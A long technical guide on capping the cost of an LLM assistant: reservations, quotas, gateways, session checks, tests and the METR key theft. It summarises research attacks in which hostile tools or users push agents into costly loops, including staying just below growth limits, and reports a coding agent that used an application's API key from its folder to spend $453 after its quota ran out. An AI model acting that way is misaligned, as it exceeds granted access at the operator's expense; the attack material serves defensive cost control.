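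An adaptive version of the method reduced the median to 2.11. The provider's own token counting brought reservations to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the cost, but took 0.94 to 1.75 seconds per call, which would add roughly 6 to 10 seconds to a six-call question. The assistant can use the quick estimate while a user has plenty of money left, and count exactly only when that estimate would lead to a refusal.

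Khan warns that a call can cost more than the backend reserved, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover. This doesn't seem to apply to every provider. *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes guidance that the company's output limit covers both reasoning and visible text, so a reservation based on that limit would be large enough. But a model might use the whole allowance on reasoning and return no answer, and the operator would still pay.

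The operator should test each model with a low limit and compare the limit with the reported usage. If the limit doesn't cover reasoning, the backend has to cap reasoning with the provider's separate setting and add that cap to every reservation.

### Rate limits, quotas and concurrency limits

A quota caps how much a user may spend in a day or month. A rate limit caps how fast they may use the service, and a concurrency limit caps how many questions can run at once.

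Many rate limits work like a bucket that refills at a steady rate. Each call takes tokens out, and when the bucket is empty the user has to wait. For the assistant, each user's bucket could hold 120,000 input tokens and refill at 60,000 a minute. The sales question uses 54,000, so a user could ask two such questions at once and then about one a minute.

A token bucket is a poor spending cap, because a user can empty a full bucket and then use the refill as well. In an example from Traefik's *Token Rate Limit & Quota*, the limit is 1,000 tokens an hour. Someone who starts with a full bucket could use almost 2,000 in the first hour. For strict budgets, Traefik recommends a sliding window, in which usage at 10:00 counts against the user until 11:00.

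Other quotas reset at a fixed time. LiteLLM's daily windows reset at midnight UTC, so a user could use up one day's quota at 23:55 and the next day's at 00:05. This is usually acceptable for a small quota, and the fixed reset time makes it easy to tell users when they can continue.

Concurrency limits matter most when the cost of a call is known only afterwards. A user who has spent $0.99 of a $1.00 quota could start 50 calls at $0.15 each and go about $7.50 over. With a limit of two calls at a time, the overrun would be less than $0.30.

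### Layering the limits

Per-user limits can't protect the service from someone with thousands of false identities, so the assistant also needs limits on groups of users and on the whole service. In the table, the tenant is a company that has bought access for 50 employees.

| Who the limit covers | Quota | Input tokens per minute | Questions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One registered user | $2 a day | 60,000 | 2 |
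| One tenant with 50 users | $60 a day | 400,000 | 10 |
| All anonymous visitors | $40 a day and $3 an hour | 100,000 | 5 |
| All free accounts | $2,500 a day | 900,000 | 30 |
| Whole service | $3,000 a day | 1.1 million | 40 |

The $2 user quota is almost three times the 72 cents an ordinary user costs with caching. The tenant's $60 quota lets some of its 50 employees use their full $2 on the same day, but not all of them. If 900 people ask a question in the peak hour and each answer takes a minute, 15 questions run at once on average, so a limit of 40 leaves plenty of room. The service's daily quota is below the provider's $5,000 cap, so the backend can refuse requests with an explanation before the provider cuts everyone off.

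A call should go ahead only if every limit that applies to it has room. The backend should reserve the money from all the relevant budgets in one transaction. If it reserved from each budget separately and found the tenant's budget empty after reserving from the user's, the user's money would stay reserved for a call that never ran.

Gateways don't always combine limits in this way. LiteLLM can set budgets for keys, users, teams, customers and the whole gateway, but a key that belongs to a team isn't subject to its owner's personal budget. An operator should test each combination by setting one limit very low and checking that the gateway refuses a call.

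The gateway also has to know whose limit to apply. Traefik can read the user's identity from a request header, but users can forge the header unless an authentication step sets it. Envoy AI Gateway can look up a different limit for each tenant. If the lookup returns nothing, a default limit applies. A result of zero suspends the tenant, so a faulty lookup that returns zero would lock out a paying customer.

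### How current gateways enforce token limits

Gateways differ mainly in whether they reserve part of the quota before the provider replies. LiteLLM and AWS do, and so does Databricks, which reserves output tokens before it admits a call, according to Microsoft's documentation. Azure's gateway and Traefik can estimate the number of tokens in the prompt but not in the reply. Envoy AI Gateway and Apigee (the gateway covered in Google Cloud's *LLMTokenQuota policy*) add a call's tokens to the total after the reply and refuse later calls once the total reaches the limit.

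| Gateway or service | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Reserves the estimated maximum cost | Replaces it with the actual cost |
| Amazon Bedrock | Deducts the input and the output limit | Adjusts the deduction to actual use |
| Azure API Management | Can estimate the prompt | Adds the reported tokens |
| Traefik | Can estimate the prompt | Adds the reported tokens |
| Envoy AI Gateway, Apigee | Check whether earlier calls used up the limit | Add the reported tokens |

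In one of Khan's experiments, LiteLLM checked the cost only after each call and went over budget in all 30 runs. Its documentation now describes reservations as on by default, but this default is still not a strict limit. The *v1.101.0rc1* release notes indicate that a call near the limit can run with a reservation smaller than its highest likely cost. The optional `fail_closed_budget_enforcement` setting makes the gateway refuse such a call.

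A reservation can also be too small because it is fixed. Hadrian, a small gateway, reserves $0.10 per request by default. The example call could cost more than that, so the operator would need to raise the default.

Bedrock's quotas control how fast a customer uses the service, and AWS bills separately for actual use. The quota reserved when a call starts can be less than the call finally uses. In one AWS example, a call sends 4,000 uncached input tokens, sets an output limit of 1,250 and receives 1,000 output tokens. AWS deducts 5,250 tokens from the quota at the start, then raises the deduction to 9,000 at the end because its final calculation counts each output token five times. An operator who gives tokens different weights should use the same weights for the reservation as for the final count.

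AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a stricter method, which stops the model mid-reply when the customer runs out of output tokens for that minute. This enforces the limit closely, but the user gets an incomplete answer and the operator has to pay for it.

### When the counter is wrong or unavailable

Each gateway server may keep its own count. Apache APISIX's *ai-rate-limiting* does this by default, so four servers with a 100,000-token limit can allow 400,000 tokens in total. MLflow's local budget tracker has the same weakness. Both can share a count through Redis instead. Azure's gateways keep a separate count in each region and, according to Microsoft's documentation, don't add them together.

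A shared count can be out of date or unavailable. If Redis restarts from an old copy, LiteLLM may let a user keep spending until it corrects the total. With its fail-closed setting on, LiteLLM also checks the main database and refuses the call if it can't confirm the balance from either source. Traefik lets calls through when Redis is unavailable. APISIX can do the same, but that setting is off by default.

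LiteLLM can also run without a database, but it then ignores the gateway-wide budget. The only warning is a line in the log at startup.

The assistant can avoid most of these problems by keeping its balances in the main database. In its peak hour it receives 900 questions that take six calls each, or 1.5 calls a second, so it has little need for a faster store. If the database is down, the backend should refuse new calls.

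### Cancelled replies and missing usage reports

When a user cancels a reply, the usage report often never arrives. In *Cancelling Stream Does Not Show Usage*, Joao_Abrantes posted a test program that cancelled an OpenAI reply after 20 pieces of text. The usage field was empty, even when the program retrieved the response afterwards. According to an answer in the thread, the report comes with the last piece of the stream, but OpenAI still records the usage for billing.

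When a user cancels a call, the backend can charge for the input tokens and any output tokens that have arrived, and mark the record as estimated. If cancelled calls were free, a user could read almost all of an answer, click stop and pay nothing. Charging the full reservation would be unfair to someone who stopped a bad answer after one sentence. In the example call, the 8,750 input tokens cost at most $0.07. If 500 output tokens had arrived, they would add $0.02, so the backend would charge $0.09.

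Hidden reasoning doesn't appear in the text the backend receives, so this estimate may be too low. With a reasoning model, the backend should keep the other $0.06 reserved until the provider's own figures are available. It could also let the reply finish in the background and discard the text, which gives an exact count, but the operator pays for the unused output.

Usage reports can also be missing from replies that finish normally. Some APIs include usage in a streamed reply only if the request sets an option for it, and LiteLLM has a setting that adds this option to every streamed request. Traefik counts a missing report as zero tokens, so its limits could stop working if a provider renamed a field. When a report is missing, the assistant's backend should settle the call at its full reservation and alert the operator if this happens repeatedly.

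Traefik also holds back a streamed reply until it has read the usage report at the end, so the user receives the whole answer at once. An operator who wants text to appear as the model writes it should count tokens in the backend instead.

### Checking the records against the invoice

The backend relies on the provider to report usage correctly. Khan simulated what happens when a provider doesn't, using data from real calls and a budget of $0.02 per session. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by 138% on average. Correcting the balance with true billing data every three calls reduced this to 593 sessions and an average overrun of 22.9%.

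Actual billing data may arrive hours later, too late to make corrections during a half-hour session. The operator can still compare each day's usage records with the provider's report and each month's with the invoice, and the kind of discrepancy suggests where to look for the cause.

| Difference | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The provider lists calls that the backend never recorded | A stolen key, or another program using the same key |
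| The calls match but the provider counts more tokens | Cancelled replies or unreported reasoning |
| The tokens match but the cost differs | An out-of-date price list |
| The backend's total is higher | High estimates, or failed calls that the provider didn't charge for |

Small differences between the backend's total and the provider's are normal. The assistant makes about 36,000 model calls a day. If users cancel 2% of them and the backend underestimates the cost of each cancelled call by 3 cents, the provider's total will be $21.60 higher, or 1.5% of the $1,440 daily bill. The operator might investigate any difference in cost above 3%. Calls that the backend never recorded need attention even if they cost only a few cents.

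When the operator finds an error, the backend should add a correcting record and leave the original unchanged, so that anyone checking the accounts can see both. The correction should always count towards the service's total. For a free user whose daily quota has already reset, the operator can absorb the difference. A tenant that pays by usage should see the correction as a separate line on its next bill.

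## Stopping sessions that cost too much

The assistant's quotas limit each user to $2 a day, but one question can use up the whole $2. An honest user would then have no answer and couldn't ask anything else until the next day. The backend therefore also needs limits on each question and each session, and must check them before every model call.

At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a 10,000-token tool result that stays in the history for 20 calls costs $1.60 without caching and about 12 cents with it. Caching doesn't reduce the price of output, so 50,000 output tokens cost $2 either way. Both costs keep growing if the agent never judges its task finished.

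### Loops that nobody intended

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly steps without a firm limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because their scanner finds only loops that are visible in the source code.

One of the loops was in a sample assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a line to the history asking for a real one and calls the model again. If the replies stay empty, the loop never stops. Other loops continued for as long as the model requested tools. That exit condition doesn't limit the number of calls, because it depends on the model's output.

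Developers can also limit the wrong loop. Suppose an agent is limited to ten steps, but the program around it restarts it whenever a checker rejects the answer. Each restart allows another ten steps, so the total has no limit. The assistant's backend should count everything done under one request identifier, including restarts.

Even a well-placed step limit doesn't cap spending. In one of Khan's tests, programs that only counted steps overshot a budget of about half a cent by up to 1,395%. The overruns were largest for models that wrote long replies.

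The model is also unreliable at deciding when to give up. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested five leading models and found that they consistently overestimated their chances on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. Stopping early would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs.

### Tools that run up the bill

A hostile tool can cause the same problem deliberately. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the text that tool servers show to an agent, such as descriptions and progress messages. The altered servers withheld the real answer for several rounds and got the model to write long filler text in each new call. They then returned the correct answer, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

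The researchers tested six models on 464 queries from two public collections. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from 87 output tokens per query to 57,255, or 658 times as many. This ratio is so high mainly because Mistral Large normally wrote very little. Attacked queries averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens on every model, and the smallest increase was 66 times. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, 57,255 tokens would cost $2.29.

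In 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and collection, the attack worked and the agent still completed the task. Safety models that read the whole exchange flagged less than 3% of the attacks, since the text was harmless apart from its length. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost, but the attack tended to use the full allowance.

Zhou and colleagues used an emulated agent with placeholder tool results and tasks that each needed only one tool, so a production service might behave differently. They also allowed up to 16,384 tokens per reply. If the assistant limits each reply to 2,000 tokens, six calls can produce at most 12,000 tokens, which cost 48 cents.

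Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied attacks that mostly increase input instead. In these attacks, a tool returns a plausible result with a lot of padding and a reason to call it again, so the padding builds up in the history.

The main experiment had 243 executions on six model families. The dollar figures come from a larger set of 256, in which 78 sessions used models with a listed price.

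| What the tool's results did | Median cost | Sessions over $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Contained similar padding every time | $1.29 | 14 of 16 |
| Varied the form and length of the padding | $1.07 | 12 of 14 |
| Sent the agent from one tool to another | $0.36 | 2 of 3 |
| Started small and grew later | $0.58 | 17 of 19 |
| Asked the model for long written output | $0.06 | 1 of 3 |
| Grew only while the agent kept going | $0.08 | 5 of 14 |
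| Ordinary sessions, with no attack | $0.01 | 0 of 9 |

The most expensive attack cost $3.40, while the most expensive of the nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025. Nine sessions are too few to establish a normal range. Even if a quarter of all ordinary sessions cost more than $0.025, a sample of nine would include none of them about one time in thirteen. The assistant's sales question costs $0.24 with caching, although it is not an attack.

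The dollar figures are also based on the full price for all input, so they overstate the cost for an operator who uses caching. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were old by September 2026. On Llama 3.3, the simplest attack always ended within two turns. Newer models might stop sooner or continue for much longer.

In a separate test, attacked and ordinary sessions all ran for exactly four turns. The attacked sessions cost between 12% less and 31% more than the ordinary ones. The very large bills came from longer sessions, so the operator should focus particularly on how many calls a session can make.

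Operators can't rely on tool developers to set these limits. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related software and found code for any such limit in only 71. A hostile developer would also leave the limits out.

### Users who keep the agent working

A hostile user can give the agent a task that never ends. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that companies rent by subscription, where extra model calls cost the customer nothing. The customer adds a tool that truthfully reports whether a background job, such as an update to the staff directory, has finished. The customer gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm, before stopping, that the job has finished. The job stays unfinished as long as other people keep changing the directory, so the agent keeps checking.

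The attack combines a user's request for confirmation with a busy directory. Neither looks suspicious, and neither works alone. In one test with Qwen3.8-27B, the agent ignored the extra tool when the user didn't ask for confirmation. When the user did ask, the agent made five tool calls and stopped if the directory was quiet, but made 40 and ran out of turns if the directory was busy.

The largest increase was on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. For one task, Claude Sonnet 5 made 29 API requests in a single clean run and a median of 2,722.5 across two attacked runs, or 93.88 times as many. It still passed the checks for the original task. On another benchmark, Toolathlon, the increase was less than twofold for every model.

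The agent was allowed only 60 turns on AppWorld, so it must have made many requests per turn, which an agent can do by writing programs. A limit on turns wouldn't have protected the services those programs called. The assistant's exchange-rate proxy avoids this problem by counting requests.

Yu and colleagues chose the tasks, simulated the changing directory, and didn't measure actual bills. In a comparison on two tasks, total tokens rose by a median of 8.70 times. The estimated increase is 1.62 times if repeated text is counted only once, so caching could remove much of the extra cost.

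The assistant doesn't let users add tools, but a user could point the web fetcher at their own page, which can change on every visit. Under a dollar quota, that user gains little, because the extra calls use up their own $2. This would hurt an operator much more if they counted questions or charged a flat fee.

An agent can also get stuck this way by accident, because many honest requests involve waiting for something. In another of the study's tests, the tool measured completion against only the changes that existed at its first check, and the agent stopped normally after 22 calls. The assistant's backend can also set the target at the first check. Ordinary code can do the waiting and call the model only when the job finishes or the time runs out.

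### Four checks before each model call

Zhang and colleagues propose that the software running the agent check four things before it sends the history back to the model. They tested three sets of limits.

| Check | What it measures | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | Tokens in one call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| | Tokens in the session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
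| Abnormal growth | Tokens added since the last call | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| | Tokens added, as a multiple of the first prompt | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Tool calls | Turns in a row that use tools | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| | Calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Calls in the session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost | Total for the session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The multiple applies only when a call adds more than 2,000 tokens. Without this minimum, a session that began with a very short prompt would fail the check as soon as a tool returned anything useful.

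In one constructed trace, an attacker who knows the moderate limits adds 9,999 tokens per call, just below the growth limit. Suppose the first prompt has 4,000 tokens, which fits the stated conditions.

| Turn | Prompt | Added | Multiple of first prompt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | none | none | Continue |
| 2 | 13,999 | 9,999 | 2.5 | Continue |
| 3 | 23,998 | 9,999 | 2.5 | Stop, because the prompt exceeds 20,000 |

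The growth check never fires, and three turns are within the tool-call limits. The prompt-size check stops the session after it has cost $0.103. Without that check, the cost check would stop it at the same turn, because the total has just passed $0.10.

The total is above $0.10 because it includes the call that crossed the limit. In another trace, where the attacker made the model write long replies, the total reached $0.105. One recorded attack that moved between tools cost $0.128 before a check stopped it. On an expensive model, a single call can exceed the limit by much more. The assistant's reservations prevent most of this. The backend can also measure the prompt before sending it, so it would refuse the third call in the table.

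Each of the three sets of limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks. Without the growth check, five of six sample attacks lasted two to four turns longer and cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much before another check stopped them.

These results come from replaying recorded sessions, and a recorded attacker can't react to the checks. The traces built to stay under the limits partly make up for this. The researchers also ran 25 live attacks. The checks stopped 23 of them, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two.

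The moderate growth check wrongly flagged only 2 of 1,050 ordinary test sessions, but the limit on consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then changed that limit to account for how fast the history was growing. The new version interrupted none of the 60, and the full set of checks still stopped every recorded attack. However, the cost limit cut off seven of the long tasks.

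The moderate limits would also stop the assistant's sales question, which exceeds both the token limit and the cost limit for a session. The researchers advise operators to set their own values. The assistant's limits could start at about three times what the sales question needs, which would allow a 40,000-token prompt, 15 tool calls and 75 cents per question. A question with 15 ordinary tool calls would stay within these limits, reaching a 34,000-token prompt and costing about 65 cents with caching. A separate limit of $1.50 per session would stop someone from getting around the question limit by asking again.

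If one tool result adds more than 10,000 tokens, the backend should first try shortening it, because the cause may be a legitimate web page that is long. If the same tool keeps returning oversized results, the backend can disconnect it for the rest of the session.

The backend can also look for repetition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests storing a hash of each recent action and its result, and treating a match as a sign of a loop. This catches an agent that repeatedly opens the same missing file. It would miss many of the directory checks, because the number of pending changes can differ each time. Comparing only the tool calls would catch those, but it would also flag some legitimate waiting.

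### Keeping, dropping or compressing old results

Much of a long history consists of old tool results, which the backend can keep in full, drop or replace with summaries. Zhang and colleagues tested all three policies on 24 tasks, 12 of each of two kinds, with models from two providers, for 144 sessions in total. When the backend dropped a result, it left a short note of its source. When it summarized one, it extracted the facts with ordinary code instead of another model call.

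The table covers the tasks that needed information from earlier results.

| Policy | Tasks completed, Mistral | Tasks completed, Groq | Extra cost of keeping everything, Mistral | Extra cost of keeping everything, Groq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | At least 10 of 12 | At least 11 of 12 | | |
| Drop | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 38.9% | 22.1% |
| Compress | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 33.0% | 29.2% |

Dropping saved money but made most of the tasks fail. Compression saved about as much money and completed nearly as many tasks as keeping everything did. On the other tasks, which repeated the important facts in each new result, keeping everything cost 21.2% to 35.9% more than the alternatives. The sessions were small, and the typical difference was about a hundredth of a cent.

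Dropping information works better when the agent can get it again. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tested agents on software tasks and found that hiding old tool results cut the cost per task by about half in several setups. The share of tasks solved ranged from 11.8% lower to 8.5% higher than when everything was kept. A programming agent can reopen a file whose contents were dropped, whereas each of the 12 tasks in the table showed a different necessary fact at every step.

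Compression may also help an agent finish more tasks without reducing its total token use. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own product, reports the same total number of tokens with and without compression, but 13% fewer tokens per solved task.

These figures understate how much the timing of compression matters for the assistant. A provider's cache works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so changing an old result means paying the full price for everything after it. Suppose the backend removes 10,000 tokens near the start of a 30,000-token cached history. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, resending the remaining 20,000 tokens costs about 16 cents extra, and each later call saves only a fifth of a cent. The session would need 78 more calls to break even. Compression paid off much sooner in the experiment because cached input cost half the normal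 price on Groq and a tenth on Mistral, compared with a fortieth for Fable.

The assistant should therefore shorten a result before adding it to the history. If the Python runner prints a table of 5,000 rows, the backend can save the table as a file and give the model the column names, the row count, a few sample rows and the file's identifier. The model can then write a program to read whatever else it needs. The assistant can wait to shorten older results until the user returns after a break, because the cache has often expired by then.

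### Fixed limits and budgets that grow with progress

A fixed limit stops a question that is nearly finished at the same cost as one that is stuck. Zhang and colleagues compared a fixed limit of $0.10 with a budget that began at $0.10, rose to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and reached $0.16 after all ten. Separate code verified each milestone, so neither the model nor a tool could raise the budget just by reporting progress.

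| Result on 24 tasks | Fixed budget | Budget extended on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 13 | 22 |
| Stopped by the budget before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The extended budget succeeded 22 times and the fixed budget 13 times, but this is weaker evidence for the extended budget than it appears. The experiment did not test a fixed limit of $0.16, which might have completed just as many tasks. The fixed limit it did test was close to the typical cost of a task, so small differences in caching could decide the result. Fixed-budget runs succeeded 4 times out of 12 when they went first, and 9 times out of 12 when they went second and could benefit from a warm cache. Extended-budget runs succeeded 11 times out of 12 in either position.

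The experiment used one model and no attacks, with the other three checks turned off. The main argument for tying the spending limit to progress is that a stuck or attacked session still stops at the lower limit, while a fixed limit would let every such session spend the full $0.16.

This works only if something outside the agent verifies the progress. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, describe an agent that ran a consumer website for about six weeks and judged its own work. It accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. When the developers switched to an outside check based on real results, the agent moved from writing analyses to shipping changes. Park and Choi offer this single uncontrolled case only as motivation for their experiments.

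Some questions users ask the assistant have milestones that code can verify. If a user asks for a chart of sales in each of 12 regions, the backend can count the chart files and confirm that each one opens and contains data. It could add 5 cents to the 75-cent limit for every finished chart, without exceeding the session's $1.50. A hostile user could ask for charts that nobody needs, but the daily quota still applies.

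Some questions, such as "what is unusual about this data?", have no milestone that code can verify. For these, the backend can pause the session when it reaches 75 cents and ask the user whether to continue. The user can judge whether the work so far is useful, and any further spending comes out of their own allowance.

### What the user should see at a limit

Many agent frameworks raise an error when they reach a limit. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK on what happens when an agent runs out of turns: "We don't have anything amazing here right now." It makes little sense to discard the agent's work, since the operator has already paid for it.

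*AdaTurn* (2026) describes an agent for questions about images that has to answer on its last permitted turn without using tools. The assistant can do something similar by reserving money for a final call without tools. If the backend sends only the question and short summaries of the results, with 5,000 input tokens and at most 1,000 output tokens, the call costs 8 cents. The agent loop would then have to stop at 67 cents instead of 75. The summaries should leave out any result that set off the growth check, because that result may contain an attacker's instructions.

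The final answer has to make clear that it is incomplete, or a user could mistake a total for 38 weeks for the whole year. The backend should write the notice itself, since it has the actual counts and the model may get them wrong. For the sales question, the notice might read:

"This answer stops after 38 of 52 weeks because the question reached its spending limit. The table so far is below. You can continue from week 39, which will use more of today's allowance, or ask about fewer weeks."

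If even the final call would exceed the user's quota, the backend can show this notice and the saved tables and charts without calling the model.

The notice should include the specific reason the session stopped, because the user's options depend on which limit was reached. Someone who has reached the daily quota needs to know when it resets, while someone who has reached the question limit can continue immediately. If a tool kept returning oversized results, the notice should include the tool's name and an option to continue without it. The notice doesn't need to include the exact growth limit, and disclosing it would help an attacker stay just below it.

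The operator should give back any allowance that a user lost to a hostile tool. A bug in the agent loop will probably affect other users too, so the backend should alert the operator when several sessions stop for the same reason.

When the user clicks "continue", the backend should resume from the saved files and summaries, because starting again would repeat the work and could reach the same limit. The click should add a fixed amount to the session's budget, such as another 40 cents, and the notice should show how much of the daily allowance that is. The backend also has to reset the count of tool calls, or the session will stop again immediately. It should leave the checks on prompt size and growth unchanged, because a user who wants a longer answer hasn't agreed to pay for unnecessary text returned by a tool.

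## Testing the controls and responding when they fail

Honest users rarely notice when a control stops working. If a code change removes the ownership check, they can still open their own files, and if a quota breaks, they get more answers. The operator therefore has to test the controls by attacking the assistant before launch and after every significant change.

### Acceptance tests

Each test needs an action, an expected result and evidence that someone else can check later. The operator can run these tests on a separate copy of the assistant, with two test accounts and a test calendar.

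| Control | Action | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request format | Add a `model` field to a question | The backend rejects the request | The error, and usage records with no new model call |
| File ownership | As user A, request user B's file from the browser, then ask the model to open it | The same error as for a file that doesn't exist | Both replies and the file store's access log |
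| Login | Cut off the identity provider, then try a new login, a request with no cookie and one with an invented cookie | The backend refuses all three | Status codes, and usage records with no new model call |
| Approval | Approve an invitation, then change one character of the guest's address | The broker refuses to send it | The broker's log and the empty test calendar |
| Sandbox network | From a sandbox, contact the metadata address and a web server the operator owns, and look up a name under the operator's domain | All three attempts fail | Logs from the firewall, the web server and the name server |
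| Sandbox limits | Run a fork bomb in one sandbox and an ordinary analysis in another | The first stops at 64 processes and the second takes its usual time | Exit status and running times |
| Quota | With $0.80 of a $1.00 quota spent, send 20 calls at once that each reserve $0.15 | One call runs | The balance and the provider's count of calls |
| Charging | Submit a settled usage record again, and resend a question while the first copy is running | The user pays once for each | Usage records, and the balance before and after |
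| Session limits | Connect a test tool that always asks for another call | The agent stops within 15 tool calls and 75 cents | The notice to the user and the request's total cost |
| Provider cap | Set the test account's cap to $1 and keep calling | The provider refuses further calls | The refusal and the final bill |

Where possible, the evidence should come from outside the component under test. For the sandbox network test, the evidence is the operator's web server log, which will contain any request that got through.

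The limit of two questions at once has to be off during the quota test, or it could hide a broken quota by refusing 18 of the calls. A fake model should wait about five seconds before replying, because an instant reply could hide the gap between the quota check and the update. *A TOCTOU Bug in My Gemini Rate Limiter* describes the same fault as in the two-tab example, with a gap of three to eight seconds while Gemini replied.

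A quota that refuses every call would also prevent overspending, so the tester should include a case in which every call fits within the budget. Khan took the $0.00060 budget that was too small to split three ways and raised it to $0.00100. All three agents then ran and spent $0.00069 between them.

Software updates can break a control that has already passed its test. LiteLLM's *v1.84.4* release notes describe a fault in the job that resets budgets at the end of each period. The job silently failed for every key created through the gateway's web interface, freezing the recorded spending and briefly letting requests past the budget. A test that never reaches the end of a period would miss this. LiteLLM accepts budget periods of 30 seconds, so testers can check the reset without waiting until midnight.

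### The theft at METR

The login test takes a few minutes, and a test like it might have prevented the theft of about $600,000 in AI credits. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an account of the theft in August. In March, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the application reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. A fault in the AI-written code silently disabled the login, leaving the application open to anyone for several days.

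| What happened | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| The researcher put a METR provider key on a personal machine and opened the application to the internet | A security review before publication, and a separate key with a small budget |
| The login failed open | Code that refuses requests when the check breaks, and an outside probe that regularly tries to get in without logging in |
| The attacker found the site, probably through public lists of new website certificates | A private network, because a secret address doesn't stay secret |
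| The attacker asked an agent for its provider key and got it | A proxy that adds the key outside the agent's reach |
| The attacker added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the machine | A sandbox that accepts no incoming connections and lasts for one session |
| The attacker used the provider key for three weeks | A cap at the provider, or an alarm that someone acts on |

The key's location mattered most. Closing the application would not have ended the theft, because the attacker could call the provider from anywhere. An agent can also misuse a key it has access to without any attacker. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a July 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, describes a coding agent running in a folder that also held an application's API keys. When its subscription quota ran out, the agent wrote a program to call the API with one of those keys and spent $453 in a day.

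METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed the theft sooner. Its staff often run very large evaluations and were used to strange rate-limit errors, many of them spurious. Its usage dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to everyone. And because the model developer had given METR free credits, there was no bill to notice and no way to put a spending limit on the key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 is therefore the credits' commercial value, not a direct financial loss.

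Separate keys would also have helped with detection. Heavy use can look normal across an organisation's evaluations, but it would stand out on a key that one researcher used for small experiments.

### How much an alarm can save

The loss from a stolen key equals the thief's spending rate multiplied by the time it takes to detect and stop the theft. The thief in the METR case spent an average of $28,600 a day, or about $1,190 an hour. The thief in the Gemini case spent about $1,715 an hour.

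The table shows the largest estimated loss, assuming an hourly alarm fires within an hour of the start, a daily alarm fires within 24 hours, and revoking the key then takes another hour. The third case is the theft that supplied Jet Night.

| Theft | Actual cost | Hourly alarm | Daily alarm | Time to reach a $5,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, $1,190 an hour | About $600,000 | $2,400 | $29,800 | 4.2 hours |
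| Gemini, $1,715 an hour | $82,314 | $3,400 | $42,900 | 2.9 hours |
| Jet Night, $125,000 an hour | Nearly $1 million | $250,000 | Nearly $1 million, because the theft was over by then | 2.4 minutes |

An hourly alarm would have been enough to contain the first two thefts, but only an automatic limit could have contained the third. The provider-side rate limits chosen for the assistant would limit any thief to about $680 of usage an hour. With those limits and an hourly alarm, the third theft would have cost at most $1,400.

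These figures assume that the alarm has current data, but it has to use the provider's records, which may be hours old. A three-hour delay would raise the loss in the Gemini case from $3,400 to $8,600.

The operator also has to choose alarm thresholds. With caching, the assistant's model calls cost about $60 in an average hour and $216 in the peak hour. An hourly alarm at $400 would leave room for a busy day, but a thief could stay below it by taking $180 an hour, or $4,300 a day. A daily alarm at $2,200 would catch that theft on the first day, so the assistant needs both alarms. Comparing the provider's records with the backend's can reveal smaller thefts.

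An hourly alarm produces more false alarms than a daily one because it checks usage 720 times a month instead of 30. If honest use exceeds the threshold in 1% of periods, the hourly alarm will go off wrongly about seven times a month and the daily one about once every three months. If each false alarm takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, the hourly alarm costs $360 a month. Without a cap, it would save $39,400 more than a daily alarm in a theft like the Gemini one, so it would pay for itself if it stopped one such theft every nine years.

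More seriously, noisy alerts lead people to ignore alarms. METR worked to eliminate them after the theft. NIST's guide to incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to tune their monitoring until both false alarms and missed attacks are at acceptable levels.

Some signs of misuse can be detected without a spending threshold. Techzine reports that most of the Gemini bill came from two models, one of them for images. The assistant never uses an image model, so a single call to one would be good evidence of a stolen key.

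With the $5,000 daily cap in place, an alarm mainly gives the operator time to revoke the stolen key before the cap cuts off honest users too. At the Gemini thief's rate, an hourly alarm would leave almost an hour to do this. Alarms should call a person, and only the cap should stop the service automatically, because otherwise seven false alarms a month would cause seven outages.

### Which checks should fail closed

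METR's login let everyone in when it broke, but a check that refuses everyone can also do a lot of damage. Google's Service Control program checks quotas on requests to Google's APIs. In May 2025 engineers added a quota check without proper error handling, according to Google's report (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 12 June a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed the program worldwide. The outage affected companies including OpenAI and Shopify, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. In a copy of the report on the status page of the software company Ventrata, Google promised to make such checks fail open.

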